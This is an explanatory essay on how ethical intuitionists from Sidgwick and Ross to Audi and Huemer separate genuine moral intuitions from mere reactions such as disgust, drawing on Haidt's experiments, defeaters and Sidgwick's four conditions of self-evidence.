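# How ethical intuitionists tell genuine moral intuitions from mere reactions

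## What is a moral intuition, and why does it need a test?

Ethical intuitionism is the view that some moral beliefs are justified even though they are not inferred from anything else. Bedke, in *Intuitionism in Ethics*, traces it to British philosophers of the late seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Samuel Clarke held, against Hobbes, that some duties are self-evident and bind people before they make any contract. Richard Price argued, against philosophers who derived morality from feeling, that we grasp the rightness of gratitude or beneficence directly through the understanding, and he called this grasp intuition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2014 entry *Intuitionism in Ethics*, which Bedke's later replaced, the view fell into disrepute in the 1940s and recovered towards the end of the twentieth century.

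Intuitionists have to say which mental states can serve as a basis for ethics. Suppose a woman thinks about punishing a man for a crime he did not commit, and it strikes her as unjust. Suppose a diner looks at a dish of fried grubs, which he has never eaten, and recoils. Both reactions occur without reasoning or choice, and both may well persist despite arguments against them. Yet intuitionists want to base ethics on reactions like the first and not on reactions like the second.

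The woman's reaction has a moral proposition as its content, while the diner only recoils from grubs and does not, so far, think anything about right and wrong. This difference can disappear, because revulsion turns into moral verdicts fairly easily. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, describes a study he ran with Koller and Dias, in which Americans and Brazilians judged acts that were offensive but harmless, such as eating one's own dead dog. Most participants said that nobody was hurt, yet they still usually called the acts wrong, and wrong universally. Whether it would bother them to watch predicted their verdicts better than their claims about harm did. A diner who goes from "disgusting" to "nobody should eat that" now has a moral proposition too, and he has not knowingly inferred it from anything.

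### Why some moral beliefs have to come first

In "Moral Knowledge," a chapter of *Ethical Intuitionism*, Huemer (2005) argues that no moral belief follows from wholly non-moral premises. A person who thinks that the United States should not have invaded Iraq in 2003 may cite the thousands of deaths that the war predictably caused and the absence of weapons of mass destruction. These facts support the conclusion only together with the further belief that killing people is prima facie wrong. That belief may rest on another moral belief, but the chain has to start from a moral belief that the person did not infer.

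W. D. Ross, the most influential intuitionist of the twentieth century, brought the term "prima facie" into ethics. A prima facie duty is a consideration that always counts for or against an act, though other considerations can outweigh it. In *What Makes Right Actions Right*, Ross finds such duties in the relation of a promiser to the person promised, or of a debtor to a creditor. When these duties conflict, Ross thinks we can only study the situation until we form a considered opinion about which is the most pressing, and "it is never more" than an opinion.

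The regress argument shows that people must hold some moral beliefs without inferring them, but intuitionists need a second claim to show that those beliefs are justified. A belief is inferentially justified when the thinker inferred it from another belief and it gets its justification from that belief, and non-inferentially justified when its justification comes from somewhere else. The usual model is perception. Someone believes that a wall is green because it looks green to her, and its looking green is not another belief that she would have to defend first. Bedke calls states like this visual appearance "unjustified justifiers". They support beliefs, but it makes no sense to ask whether they are themselves justified.

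Coherentists reject this view because they think a belief is justified by its fit with other beliefs. McMahan (2013), in *Moral Intuition*, objects that on their view we could discard any conviction, however compelling, if our other beliefs would cohere better without it. He proposes a compromise in which intuitions are evidence of deeper moral principles. The principles provide the justification, but people can discover them only by working back from cases.

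A non-inferential judgement need not be instant. McMahan compares a complicated moral case to a complex work of art, which one may have to examine in detail before judging it. Ross also allowed that a person may see intuitively something that she could have inferred. Whether a judgement is an intuition depends on how the person arrived at it, which can differ from one person to the next. "Killing a person is generally wrong" is an intuition for someone who finds it compelling as it stands, but a conclusion for someone who generalises it from particular cases or deduces it from what God prohibits.

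### Belief, inclination, seeming or competence

Philosophers who accept all this still disagree about what kind of state an intuition is. The simplest account is that it is a belief. McMahan describes an intuition as a moral judgment that does not result from inference, and Ross treated the convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people as the data of ethics. This account is close to ordinary speech, but if the intuition that agony is bad is just the belief that agony is bad, then the intuition cannot justify the belief.

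Timothy Williamson and Ernest Sosa have proposed that an intuition is something weaker, an inclination to believe. Their account allows for people who have an intuition but resist it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that being inclined to believe something does not justify believing it. Bedke adds that people can be inclined to believe something without its seeming true to them in the relevant way. A father's inclination to believe that his son is innocent might be an example.

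On the account that now has the most defenders, an intuition is a seeming, a state distinct from belief in which something appears to be the case. Huemer defines an intuition as a seeming that does not depend on inference and that comes from thinking about a proposition, as opposed to perceiving, remembering or introspecting. The best evidence that such states exist apart from beliefs comes from a few invented cases that moral philosophers use constantly:

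- Switch: a runaway trolley will kill five people on the track. A bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one.
- Footbridge: the trolley is heading for the five again, and the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path, which will kill him.
- Transplant: five patients will die unless they receive organs, each a different one. A healthy patient, in for a checkup, is compatible with all five, and a doctor could kill him and distribute his organs.

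Most people approve of turning the trolley and reject the other two killings. Consequentialists, who hold that the right act is always the one with the best overall consequences, must endorse the transplant if nothing else is at stake. Even they admit that it seems wrong, though they don't believe it is. Huemer also notes that most people struggle to explain why they accept one sacrifice and reject another, which makes it unlikely that they derived their answers from a theory they already held. This matters to him because intuitions that followed from theory could not help anyone choose between theories.

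The remaining account ties intuitions to conceptual competence. Someone who has the concept of a vixen can tell, from that alone, that a vixen is female. Perhaps someone who has the concept of a moral reason can likewise tell that excruciating pain is a reason not to burn a person with a red-hot poker, to use Robert Audi's example. Bedke objects that this account counts too many opponents as conceptually incompetent. A person may master the relevant concepts, reflect properly and still reject a particular intuition, without seeming to make the kind of mistake she would make by denying that vixens are female.

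Audi's example is part of a larger theory of self-evidence, in which a self-evident proposition is a truth that one is justified in believing simply by adequately understanding it. Such a truth need not be obvious, since obviousness, unlike self-evidence, varies from person to person. Audi thinks it is self-evident that a grandmother can give birth to her own grandchild, though many people need a moment to see it. Sarah McGrath points out that a claim can also be obvious without being self-evident. Most people find it obvious that encouraging children to smoke is wrong, but someone who had never heard what smoking does could understand the claim perfectly and have no justification for believing it. Still, it is odd to say that understanding justifies a belief, since hardly anyone who was asked why she believes that agony is bad would answer "because I understand it". The Stanford Encyclopedia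 of Philosophy suggests instead that understanding brings the proposition clearly to mind, and that its seeming true justifies the belief.

These accounts classify the diner's reaction differently. On the belief account, he has a moral intuition once he believes, without inferring it, that nobody should eat grubs. On the inclination account, he has one as soon as he is inclined to believe this. On the seeming account, he has one if the proposition strikes him as true when he thinks about it, but not if he merely feels sick and jumps to a verdict. The competence account excludes his reaction most clearly, since nothing in the concept of wrongness connects it with grubs, but its standard also excludes many people who disagree in good faith.

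### What psychologists mean by the word

Psychologists use "intuition" more broadly. Haidt defines a moral intuition as the sudden appearance in consciousness of a moral judgment, including a feeling of good or bad, like or dislike, without any awareness of having searched, weighed evidence or inferred a conclusion. This definition excludes the judgment McMahan's patient judge reaches about a complex case, because it comes slowly, and it also excludes judgments made without feeling. Haidt requires only that people be unaware of inferring, so a judgment reached by rapid, unconscious inference can count as an intuition for him but not for Huemer.

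Many psychologists sort thinking into a fast, automatic system and a slow, deliberate one, and place intuitions in the fast one. Bedke points out that hunches and impulses probably come from there too, including many in which no proposition seems true. He concludes that experiments on what psychologists call intuitions may not be about the states that intuitionists care about. His caution is fair, but it would be more reassuring if people could reliably distinguish those states from hunches and impulses in their own case.

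An experiment that Thalia Wheatley ran with Haidt suggests that people sometimes cannot tell a moral intuition from a mere reaction. Haidt reports in *The New Synthesis in Moral Psychology* that they hypnotised subjects and suggested to them that they would feel a flash of disgust on reading an ordinary word, "take" for half of them and "often" for the others. Subjects then condemned moral violations more harshly when the story contained their word. In one story with no violation, Dan, a student council president, picks discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. Most subjects who felt the disgust overrode it, but a third of them said that Dan's action was wrong to some degree, and nobody in the other condition did. A few gave reasons, such as that Dan was a "popularity-seeking snob". The experiment shows that a person can, with apparent sincerity, mistake a planted feeling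 for a perception of wrongness, though the set-up is artificial and doesn't show how often such mistakes happen in ordinary life.

### Fallible intuitions and what defeats them

Intuitionists cannot dismiss every error as a mere reaction, because genuine intuitions can also be false. Karl Popper attacked intuitionism for treating intuition as an infallible authority. Huemer replies that few if any intuitionists ever claimed this, and that a starting point can still be open to revision.

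His model is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines are equally long, but the fins at their ends point inwards on one and outwards on the other, which makes one line look longer. Someone who has never seen the illusion is justified in believing that it is longer. Philosophers call information that removes or weakens such a justification a defeater, though in this case it doesn't change how the lines look. Measuring the lines with a ruler provides a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think the belief is false. A psychologist who explains that such fins distort apparent length provides an undercutting defeater, because even though she hasn't measured these two lines, how they look is no longer good evidence of their length.

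Moral intuitions can be both undercut and rebutted. If a subject in the hypnosis experiment learns what the experimenters did to him, he has an undercutting defeater. He now knows that his disgust is no guide to whether Dan behaved badly, though he hasn't learned that Dan behaved well. In a weightier example from McMahan, most white people in the American South before the Civil War thought it obvious that slavery was justified, and crude self-interest lay behind their conviction. Rebutting a moral intuition normally takes another moral belief with stronger support, because measuring the non-moral facts is not enough on its own.

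Walter Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that undercutting defeaters are everywhere in ethics. Self-interest, emotion, disagreement and the wording of a case all affect what people find intuitive, so he argues that anyone who knows this must check a moral intuition before relying on it, and that a belief that depends on a check is inferred. If he is right, testing an intuition removes the non-inferential justification that intuitionists claim for it. Nathan Ballantyne and Joshua Thurow answer, in Bedke's account of the exchange, that one can defeat a defeater. A visitor who hears that a gallery has red lighting should stop trusting how the paintings' colours look. When she learns that the lighting is normal, she can again believe that a painting is red because it looks red. This seems the better view when a check only removes a doubt, though Sinnott-Armstrong's description fits when the check supplies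 new evidence for the verdict itself.

### What a test could be testing

A condition on intuitions can be a defining condition, which a mental state must meet to be a moral intuition at all, or a reliability condition, which makes a moral intuition that meets it more trustworthy. The diner's nausea fails a defining condition, so it never gave a moral belief any support that could be defeated. The slaveholder's conviction may have been an intuition by any definition, and the objection to it is that it was untrustworthy.

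McMahan requires only that an intuition not be inferred, and leaves the rest to later filtering. Huemer also requires a seeming that comes from thought, and he counts an intuition as more credible if it is strong, widely shared, simple in content and free from bias. George Bealer adds the requirement that the proposition appear necessary. Sabine Roeser and Antti Kauppinen broaden the definition by giving moral emotions a role that Huemer and Bealer reserve for the intellect. Ross's requirement that the convictions come from thoughtful and well-educated people is a reliability condition. Audi's requirement of adequate understanding is harder to classify, but it is closer to a reliability condition, because someone without that understanding can still believe a self-evident proposition and lack only the justification it would give. Haidt defines intuition but gives no reliability condition,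 because he is describing how people judge and makes no claim about how they ought to.

In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics* separated the question whether moral intuitions are valid from the question whether they exist. His four conditions for the highest attainable certainty bear on the first. On the second, he warns that people often confuse moral intuitions with blind impulses, vague preferences, the results of half-unconscious reasoning, and current opinions that seem self-evident only because they are familiar. He thought each person has to settle by introspection whether he has an intuition, and that because introspection is fallible, the only way to correct careless reflection is to reflect more carefully. Hurka, in *Common Themes from Sidgwick to Ewing*, finds that Sidgwick's successors Hastings Rashdall and A. C. Ewing also insisted on distinguishing real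 apprehension from what only resembles it, and he quotes another, H. A. Prichard, as doubting that the self-evident is "easy to reach".

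## What four conditions did Sidgwick set?

As an undergraduate at Cambridge, Sidgwick had to study William Whewell's *Elements of Morality*, a textbook of intuitionist ethics. It left him with the lasting impression that intuitionists were "hopelessly loose (as compared to mathematicians)" in their definitions and axioms, as he recalls in a note printed in the preface to *The Methods of Ethics* (1907). His four conditions hold moral axioms to a standard closer to that of mathematics.

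If a proposition seems self-evident and fully meets all four, it has the highest degree of certainty attainable. That is not a guarantee of truth, since Sidgwick too regards intuitions as fallible. Nor does he demand perfection. The premises of an inquiry have to meet the conditions approximately if its conclusions are to be trustworthy. *Methods of Ethics* gives the conditions in this order:

1. Clarity: the terms of the proposition must be clear and precise. People readily agree that we ought to give every man his own, but the maxim doesn't tell them whether the eldest son should inherit the whole estate, or whether competition should set the price of labour. While the terms stay loose, there may be no definite proposition that they all accept.
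2. Reflection: the thinker must make sure by careful reflection that the proposition is self-evident. A strong feeling can pass for an intuition, since "whatever we desire we are apt to pronounce desirable", and so can an opinion that someone has merely heard very often.
3. Consistency: propositions accepted as self-evident must not conflict with each other. If two of them collide, at least one is wrong or needs qualifying. Sidgwick adds that the thinker may have mistaken a derived rule for an axiom, and he complains that moralists tend to leave such conflicts for another day.
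4. Consensus: nobody whose judgment the thinker has equal reason to trust should deny the proposition. Someone's denial shows that there is an error somewhere, and she cannot assume that it isn't hers, though how far this should shake her is a large question in itself.

Hurka, in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, asks why the other conditions are needed if a thinker who meets the reflection condition has already made sure that a proposition is self-evident. He suggests that Sidgwick stated the condition carelessly. On this reading, the thinker makes sure that she really is in the state she takes herself to be in, one in which the proposition strikes her as true just because she understands it. Reflection therefore tests a defining condition of intuition, while consistency and consensus are reliability conditions, and a person can have a genuine intuition of something false. Clarity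 belongs with reflection, because it is hard to see how anyone could understand an unclear proposition well enough to intuit it.

Hurka also objects that all this self-examination and comparison fits badly with Sidgwick's description of intuition as immediate. Skelton (2010), in *Henry Sidgwick’s Moral Epistemology*, offers an answer by arguing that the tests help a thinker exclude errors but add nothing to the justification of what she intuits. She is like the gallery visitor who checks the lighting and then goes back to trusting her eyes. Skelton reads the consensus condition the same way, so that disagreement lowers confidence but agreement doesn't raise it.

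### Honour and etiquette

People don't mistake knowledge of the law for intuition, because they know it comes from statutes and law reports. The influence of custom is harder to notice, and Sidgwick illustrates it with the code of honour and the rules of etiquette. A well-bred Victorian could see at a glance that an act was dishonourable or rude, as clearly as he could see that another was wrong, and he felt an impulse to conform without wanting any further reason. It took some thought to discover that the opinion of well-bred people is the final authority on honour, and the custom of polite society the final authority on politeness. He might even admit that a man was dishonoured while thinking his conduct admirable.

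The speed and vividness of a judgment therefore do little to show that it is a moral intuition. Sidgwick adds that we can usually find some element in other people's morality, even in our own age and country, that seems to us as conventional as etiquette. We may reasonably suspect that our own morality contains such an element too, and should examine any rule we obey from habit.

The comparison with etiquette is weak in one respect, because people who think about etiquette will usually agree that it depends on custom, but people who absorbed a moral rule from custom usually won't agree that the rule does. A slaveholder who found it obvious that slavery was just did not think his neighbours' approval made it just, and he could have reflected for a long time without noticing their influence. Sidgwick partly allows for this in *Methods of Ethics*, where he says that talking with other people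 can help a person reflect, and that asking how the apparent intuition arose can also help, though less.

### What happens to the rule about promises

Sidgwick applies these tests to most of ordinary morality over several chapters. He has the highest hopes for the duty to keep promises, which seems to him simpler, more certain and more definite than the rules he examined earlier.

Sidgwick begins by asking what the duty to keep a promise is. If a man merely says that he intends to give up alcohol for a year and then drinks after a week, people laugh at him, but if he had pledged to give it up, they blame him as untrustworthy. Sidgwick concludes that the duty is to satisfy expectations that one has intentionally raised, and that a promise is complete when both sides understand it in the same sense.

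Suppose a woman promises to lend her brother money to open a shop. Most people will accept some qualifications to the rule that promises must be kept as soon as they hear them. Her brother can release her from the promise. She is also not bound to lend him money she already owes to someone else, since otherwise anyone could escape a duty by promising not to perform it. Sidgwick thinks such qualifications do not weaken the rule. Most people could not define a circle as a figure whose boundary is everywhere equidistant from its centre, but once the definition is explained, they recognise it as the perfect type of the roundness they already had in mind. They might recognise a careful definition of a binding promise in the same way.

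Fraud is more difficult. If the brother lied about having a lease, and the promise was conditional on the lease, his sister is free. If she promised unconditionally, but everyone understood that she would not have done so without the lie, most people would probably let her off too. The case is less clear if the lie was only one of several things that moved her, if he told no lie but kept quiet about his debts, or if he sincerely believed he had the lease. *Methods of Ethics* points out that the law often holds a buyer to his bargain when the seller has concealed a defect, but this doesn't settle what is morally binding. Sidgwick finds common opinion doubtful on nearly all of these points, and on promises obtained partly by intimidation.

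Suppose instead that the brother was honest, but that the street has since closed to traffic and the shop is sure to fail. Probably everyone would say that he ought to release her. If he refuses, some people think she is still bound by her promise. Others think that every promise carries an unspoken condition that circumstances stay much the same, which makes what anyone has promised much less definite. If he is travelling and can't be reached, nobody can release her, and she has to guess what he would want now. If the loan would ruin her, many conscientious people would say that she ought to break her word, although they don't normally excuse someone from a promise just because it was foolish.

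She may also come to believe that the money will harm her brother, perhaps because he has started gambling, while he insists that it won't. Sidgwick compares this to the case of a man who is stubbornly convinced that a poison is wholesome food. It would be a crime to give it to him, and nobody thinks a promise would change this. Her judgment can therefore override her brother's wishes in an extreme case, but Sidgwick finds no clear answer in common opinion about when she must defer to him in less extreme ones.

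By the end of the discussion in *Methods of Ethics*, he can claim a clear consensus only for a rule with many conditions. A promise is binding if:

- the promiser has a clear belief about how the promisee understood it;
- the promisee is still able to release the promiser, but unwilling to;
- nobody obtained it by force or fraud;
- it does not conflict with definite prior obligations;
- we do not believe that keeping it will harm the promisee or demand a disproportionate sacrifice from the promiser;
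- circumstances have not materially changed.

Few readers will find that this long rule strikes them as true in the way that "keep your promises" does. Sidgwick concludes in *Methods of Ethics* that people are confident about the short rule only through "inadvertence", and that they become hesitant once they fairly consider the qualifications. In Hurka's summary of this pattern of argument, the short rule seems self-evident and wins general agreement, but it is neither clear nor consistent with other duties. Adding the qualifications makes it clear and consistent, but it then no longer seems self-evident or wins general agreement.

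Sidgwick does not conclude that the rule that he ought to keep his promises is false, but he says it seems to him to need a justification. He also thinks he can see where the justification lies. If the duty rests on another person's reliance, its strength seems to depend on how much harm it would do to disappoint that person. This leads towards utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall.

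### The axioms that Sidgwick kept

Three principles fare better in his eyes, and he states them in *Methods of Ethics*:

- Justice: if a kind of conduct is right for one person and not for another, there must be some difference between the two cases besides the fact that they are different people.
- Prudence: a person should aim at his good on the whole, and the mere fact that a good comes later is no reason to care less about it.
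- Benevolence: each person is morally bound to regard anyone else's good as much as his own, except where he judges it to be smaller, or less certainly knowable or attainable by him.

Sidgwick derives benevolence from two further propositions that he finds self-evident. One is that nobody's good matters more than anyone else's from what he calls the point of view of the universe. The other is that a rational being is bound to aim at good generally, not merely at a part of it.

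Sidgwick tries to make these principles clear. For example, he rejects the usual wording of the Golden Rule because a man might wish for an accomplice in sin and be willing to return the favour. He holds that he ought not to prefer his own lesser good to another's greater good, and on reflection he finds this as evident as the axiom that equals added to equals make equals. Prudence and benevolence are also hard to explain as disguised impulses, since most people's impulses favour themselves and the present. As evidence of consensus, he cites Clarke and Kant, and he thinks a "plain man" would agree without hesitation that it is wrong to pursue his own happiness if that means sacrificing someone else's greater happiness. He admits that the ordinary duty of benevolence seems less demanding. His explanation is that people usually do the most good by looking after those close to them.

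The axioms are this clear partly because they have little content. The conditions apply only to "significant" propositions, and "one ought to aim at one's own good" may not be one, since "good" may simply mean what one ought to aim at. Sidgwick therefore adds "on the whole", which brings in the equal treatment of present and future. *Sidgwick on Practical Reason* (O'Neill, 2001) points out that the axiom of justice is so weak that an egoist and a utilitarian can both accept it, so it cannot help anyone choose between their theories. Sidgwick himself says that his axioms are too abstract to show immediately what to do in a particular case.

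Prudence also faces a counterexample, which Hurka takes from Derek Parfit. A hospital patient with temporary amnesia learns that either he had a long, painful operation yesterday or he will have a shorter, less painful one today. He will hope that he had the long one yesterday. This hope seems reasonable, though it means caring less about a greater pain because it is past. The example counts against Sidgwick's claim that we never have reason to care more about one moment than another just because of when it occurs. It counts less against the practical rule that one should not prefer a smaller present good to a greater future one, because nobody can choose what happened yesterday.

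### Did he apply the conditions evenly?

Some early reviewers read Sidgwick's chapters on ordinary morality as hostile criticism from outside. He protested that the morality he examined was as much his own as any man's. Hurka nonetheless thinks Sidgwick treated it unfairly, because he tested its rules rigorously but barely tested his own axioms.

His main complaint is that Sidgwick lacked a clear grasp of what Ross later called a prima facie duty. In one of Ross's examples, someone who has promised to meet a friend comes across an accident and could help the injured. He has a prima facie duty to keep the promise and a stronger one to help. These claims would contradict each other only if both were about what he ought to do all things considered, so the rule about promises needs no exception for accidents. The promise still counts, which is why he should feel some compunction about breaking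 it and may owe his friend something in return.

Ross's idea resolves only some of the sister's difficulties. It works for the loan that would ruin her or harm her brother, because she can say that the promise counts in favour of lending but something else outweighs it. It is less useful for the lease and the concealed debts, where people disagree about whether she has any duty that could be outweighed. Hurka grants that this is a serious problem, because if it is self-evident that promises bind, it ought to be evident which promises do. Ross answered that the conditions both parties accepted, even tacitly, set the limits of a promise, but people can disagree about what tacit acceptance involves. Hurka adds that the problem may affect every claim to self-evident moral knowledge. Benevolence, for instance, leaves open whether we should aim at the greatest total of happiness or the highest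 average.

He also charges that Sidgwick's axioms rely on the same ambiguity as the rule about promises. If benevolence means only that everyone's good counts equally unless some other duty outweighs it, many people will accept it, perhaps including Kant. But it then leaves room for duties not to lie or kill, so it doesn't establish utilitarianism. If it means that one must always do what is best for everyone, it permits killing an innocent person for a slightly greater benefit to others, which no plain man would unhesitatingly accept.

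Shaver, in *Sidgwick's Axioms and Consequentialism*, defends Sidgwick by adopting the weaker reading, on which each axiom states one duty, seen from the point of view of the universe, but not necessarily the only one. A believer in ordinary morality can then accept the axioms, and Sidgwick reaches consequentialism from them by arguing that no other duty meets his conditions. Hurka replies that utilitarianism then rests partly on a long argument against its rivals, not on self-evident axioms alone. Shaver himself doesn't think that Sidgwick has wholly successful replies to the worry that he was unfair to ordinary morality. Skelton, another sympathiser, calls Sidgwick "rather less than scrupulous" in checking that his own intuitions meet his conditions.

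Since the conditions need only be approximately met, an axiom with some faults could still be better than a rule with more. But the weak reading makes the difference between them smaller. "Everyone's good counts equally" and "a promise always counts for something" are both short, attractive and unclear in borderline cases. Sidgwick still separates them because the rule about promises seems to him to need a further reason and benevolence doesn't. This is a report of his own reflection, and Ross, who reflected no less carefully, found the duty to keep promises as basic as any. Because they disagreed, neither man was entitled to certainty under the consensus condition.

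### The dualism of practical reason

Sidgwick's most serious difficulty came from his own convictions. He found the principle of benevolence evident, but he also found it evident that it is reasonable for each person to seek his own greatest happiness, a view philosophers call rational egoism. In the preface to the second edition, he writes that he holds both principles with equal conviction and that he learned this "Dualism of the Practical Reason" from the sermons of Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop. Skorupski notes in *Three Methods and a Dualism* that Sidgwick distinguished three methods of ethics but thought only egoism and the impartial pursuit of good had a basis in practical reason.

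Egoism depends on intuition as much as utilitarianism does. O'Neill points out that an egoist needs the axiom of prudence to explain why he should give up what he wants now for the sake of his later interests. The egoist also has a reply to benevolence, because Sidgwick allows that the distinction between one person and another is real and fundamental. A person may therefore reasonably care about his own life in a way that he doesn't care about anyone else's.

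The two principles conflict whenever a person would lose more happiness by helping others than he would ever get back. On Shaver's reading, the axioms need not contradict each other, because an egoist can agree about how things look from the point of view of the universe without adopting that point of view. Hurka objects that Sidgwick himself described a contradiction between apparent intuitions, and that he also said a consistent egoist must avoid claiming anything about universal good.

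Sidgwick thought that a God who rewarded virtue after death would remove the conflict, because benevolence would then always be in the agent's own interest. Hurka reports that G. E. Moore and C. D. Broad, two later Cambridge philosophers, were baffled by this. Even if egoism and benevolence recommended the same acts, they would still give rival explanations of why those acts were right. If the principles do contradict each other, the consistency condition implies that at least one is mistaken or needs qualifying, but it cannot show which. Careful reflection had left Sidgwick equally convinced of both.

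## Which judgments count as considered for Ross and Audi?

Ross trusted ordinary convictions from the start, whereas Sidgwick let a common-sense rule into ethics only if it passed his tests, which few did. In a sentence Bedke quotes, Ross says that ethics finds its data in the moral convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people", as natural science finds its data in what people see and hear.

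*The Right and the Good* (1930) uses these data against Moore's theory that the right act is always the one that produces the most good. Suppose a man could do exactly as much good by keeping a promise as by helping someone to whom he has promised nothing. On Moore's theory, it doesn't matter which he does. Ross would not hesitate to keep the promise, and he expects readers who ask themselves what they really think to agree. Such reflection leads him to list seven prima facie duties: to keep promises, make amends, return favours, distribute happiness according to merit, help others, improve oneself, and avoid injuring anyone.

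Ross regards his main convictions about prima facie duties as knowledge. He considers some of his other convictions only fallible opinions, because they depend on an imperfect study of how some institution or type of action works out in practice. His later lecture *The Knowledge of What Is Right* (1939) gives the example of the belief that indiscriminate charity is wrong. Someone who believes this may once have thought through the likely effects and now remember only the principle.

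McGrath's similar example of something obvious but not self-evident is that it is wrong to encourage children to smoke. Most thoughtful people say this without going through an argument, but they rely on what they once learned about smoking.

### From matches to principles

Ross also sets a condition on the thinker. In the chapter *What Makes Right Acts Right?* he says that the principles of duty become evident once a person has "reached sufficient mental maturity" and has given them enough attention. They are not evident from birth, or when someone first attends to them.

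Ross compares learning moral principles to learning arithmetic. A child finds that two matches and two more make four, and that the same is true of balls on a wire. By reflecting on such discoveries, she comes to see that it is the nature of two and two to make four. Similarly, she sees that keeping one particular promise is prima facie right, and then that keeping another is. When she can think in general terms, she sees that keeping any promise is prima facie right.

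In the 1939 lecture Ross calls this process "intuitive induction". In ordinary induction the cases are evidence, as when someone who has seen a thousand white swans expects the next one to be white. In intuitive induction the cases help a person grasp the principle, which then needs no evidence beyond itself, so she can learn it from the cases without inferring it from them.

Ross argues that people's earliest moral judgments can't have been deduced from principles, because people had to decide how to behave in particular circumstances before anyone theorised about duty. He imagines helping a blind man through traffic and thinking the act right because it relieves distress. This suggests that he is applying a general rule about distress, and he grants that he certainly had at least a latent grasp of one. But he says he never has to infer from a rule that a kind act is right, because he can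 see that it is.

He concedes that many people accept most of their moral principles on authority all their lives. But he thinks a person can tell by careful introspection which principles she has borrowed and which she sees for herself, just as she can tell which mathematics she once took from a teacher and which she now understands. He also argues that any chain of authorities must end with someone who believed the principle on its merits.

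Neither argument is very strong. A student who wonders whether she understands a theorem can try to prove it, but Ross holds that nobody can prove the basic duties. And a chain of authorities might end with someone who laid down a rule because it suited him.

### Where self-evidence stops

Ross limits self-evidence to prima facie duties. An isosceles triangle has two equal angles whatever its other properties, but whether an act that keeps a promise is right depends on what else it does. We are never certain that a particular act is right, for two reasons. The act will probably affect many people over time, for good or ill, in ways nobody can foresee. We also cannot deduce whether it is right, since no principle fixes how much a benefit to a friend weighs against a harm to a stranger.

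Ross compares the final moral judgment to a judgment of how beautiful a poem is. A poem may be beautiful in some respects and not in others, and a reader doesn't judge its beauty as a whole by reasoning from its particular merits and defects. The final moral judgment is likewise only a "probable opinion". Reflection makes us more likely to do our duty than caprice would, and Ross says we must be content with that.

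The verdicts on Switch and Footbridge are therefore opinions for Ross, because they concern what someone ought to do all things considered. He does claim to know that killing a person always counts against an act and that saving lives always counts in its favour. Stratton-Lake (2016), in *Intuition, Self-Evidence, and Understanding*, similarly claims to know that pleasure is better than agony, but not that it is right to turn the trolley. He points out that the trolley stories omit many details, such as why the people are on the track.

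### Audi's four marks

Ross did not explain what self-evidence is, as Kaspar (2022) notes in *Rossian Intuitionism without Self-Evidence?*. Audi does define it. On his definition, adequately understanding a self-evident truth is enough to justify believing it, and anyone who believes it on the basis of that understanding knows it. Locke had said that whoever understands such a proposition assents to it. Audi drops this requirement, so a person can understand a self-evident proposition and have justification for believing it without believing it.

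Audi's account of an intuition is separate, since an intuition is a state of mind and self-evidence belongs to propositions. He describes an intuition as a belief with four marks:

- Not inferred: the person does not currently hold it on the basis of a premise, though she could perhaps construct an argument for it.
- Firm: she has made up her mind, and would change it only for a weighty reason, such as a conflict with another intuition.
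- Understood: she forms the belief in the light of an adequate understanding of what she believes.
- Held before theory: the belief is not a theoretical hypothesis and does not depend on a theory for its support.

Stratton-Lake thinks the last mark is unnecessary, because a belief that depends on a theory is already inferred. The requirement of understanding does most to exclude mere reactions. The hypnotised subject who condemned Dan need not have inferred anything or held any theory, and he may have been quite sure. His belief fails this requirement because it came from planted disgust rather than from his understanding of what Dan did, though he was in no position to notice this.

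Stratton-Lake objects that people can have intuitions they don't believe. One of his examples is Ross, who had the intuition that he had no duty to seek innocent pleasure for himself but did not believe it. Ross thought people want their own pleasure so strongly that they seldom stop to ask whether pursuing it is a duty. Audi has since accepted that some intuitions are seemings.

### What it takes to understand a principle

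Audi (2018) argues in *Understanding, self-evidence, and justification* that someone can grasp the words of a self-evident proposition and still not be justified in believing it. According to Dabbagh (2018), in *The Seeming Account of Self-Evidence*, Audi thinks adequate understanding also requires the ability to apply the proposition to a wide range of cases, withhold it where it doesn't apply, and see some of what follows from it.

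Audi gives the example "if there have never been any siblings, there have never been any first cousins". A person can know every word and still hesitate until she works out that first cousins are the children of siblings. To understand Ross's principle about promises, she would have to see that it doesn't require her to keep every promise, and that it differs from the claim that keeping promises usually does good.

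Audi thinks Ross was wrong to liken his principles of duty to mathematical axioms. Audi says a proposition has hard self-evidence when people understand it at once and cannot help believing it, nothing could defeat their justification for it, and no other proposition is better justified. Ross's principles have only soft self-evidence, which lacks all of these features. People need to reflect to appreciate them, and Audi allows that a philosopher might derive them from a deeper principle, such as Kant's categorical imperative.

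### Judging a letter as a whole

Audi argues that a principle can take reflection to appreciate without being inferred. He distinguishes two ways of reaching a conclusion, which Dabbagh illustrates with Audi's example of a letter of recommendation that describes itself as strong. One reader notices that the writer never directly praises the applicant, and infers that the letter is weak. Audi calls this a conclusion of inference. Another reader takes in the letter as a whole, senses commitment and indirect praise in it, and judges it to be strong. Audi calls this a conclusion of reflection and counts it as non-inferential. He compares it to recognising an old school friend after many years. Someone may be able to list the features by which she recognised the friend, but she did not use them as premises.

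Dabbagh replies that recognising a face is very unlike recognising that a proposition is true. He also raises the worry that people reflect on a principle by imagining cases and drawing inferences about them, and that these inferences look a lot like premises. He answers that adequate understanding requires only the ability to draw inferences from the principle, and that using this ability is not the same as arguing for the principle. This seems right when a thinker works out what a principle implies to understand it. But if she accepts the principle because its implications strike her as correct, those implications are her evidence for it, and her belief is inferred.

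Elizabeth Tropman doubts that Audi's example of reading a letter helps explain how we know prima facie duties. To see that a promise gives us some reason to act, we need to consider only one aspect of an act, whereas Audi's reader considers the whole letter. Dabbagh answers that someone can also reflect on part of the letter. Even so, the example more closely resembles Ross's final verdict on an act, which we reach in the same way that we judge a poem.

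A conclusion reached without inference can still be a bad one. A reader who dislikes an applicant's surname may come away with an overall impression that the applicant is weak, and may be unable to say why. Audi's distinction shows that a considered judgment need not be inferred, but it doesn't separate insight from prejudice.

### How could understanding justify a belief?

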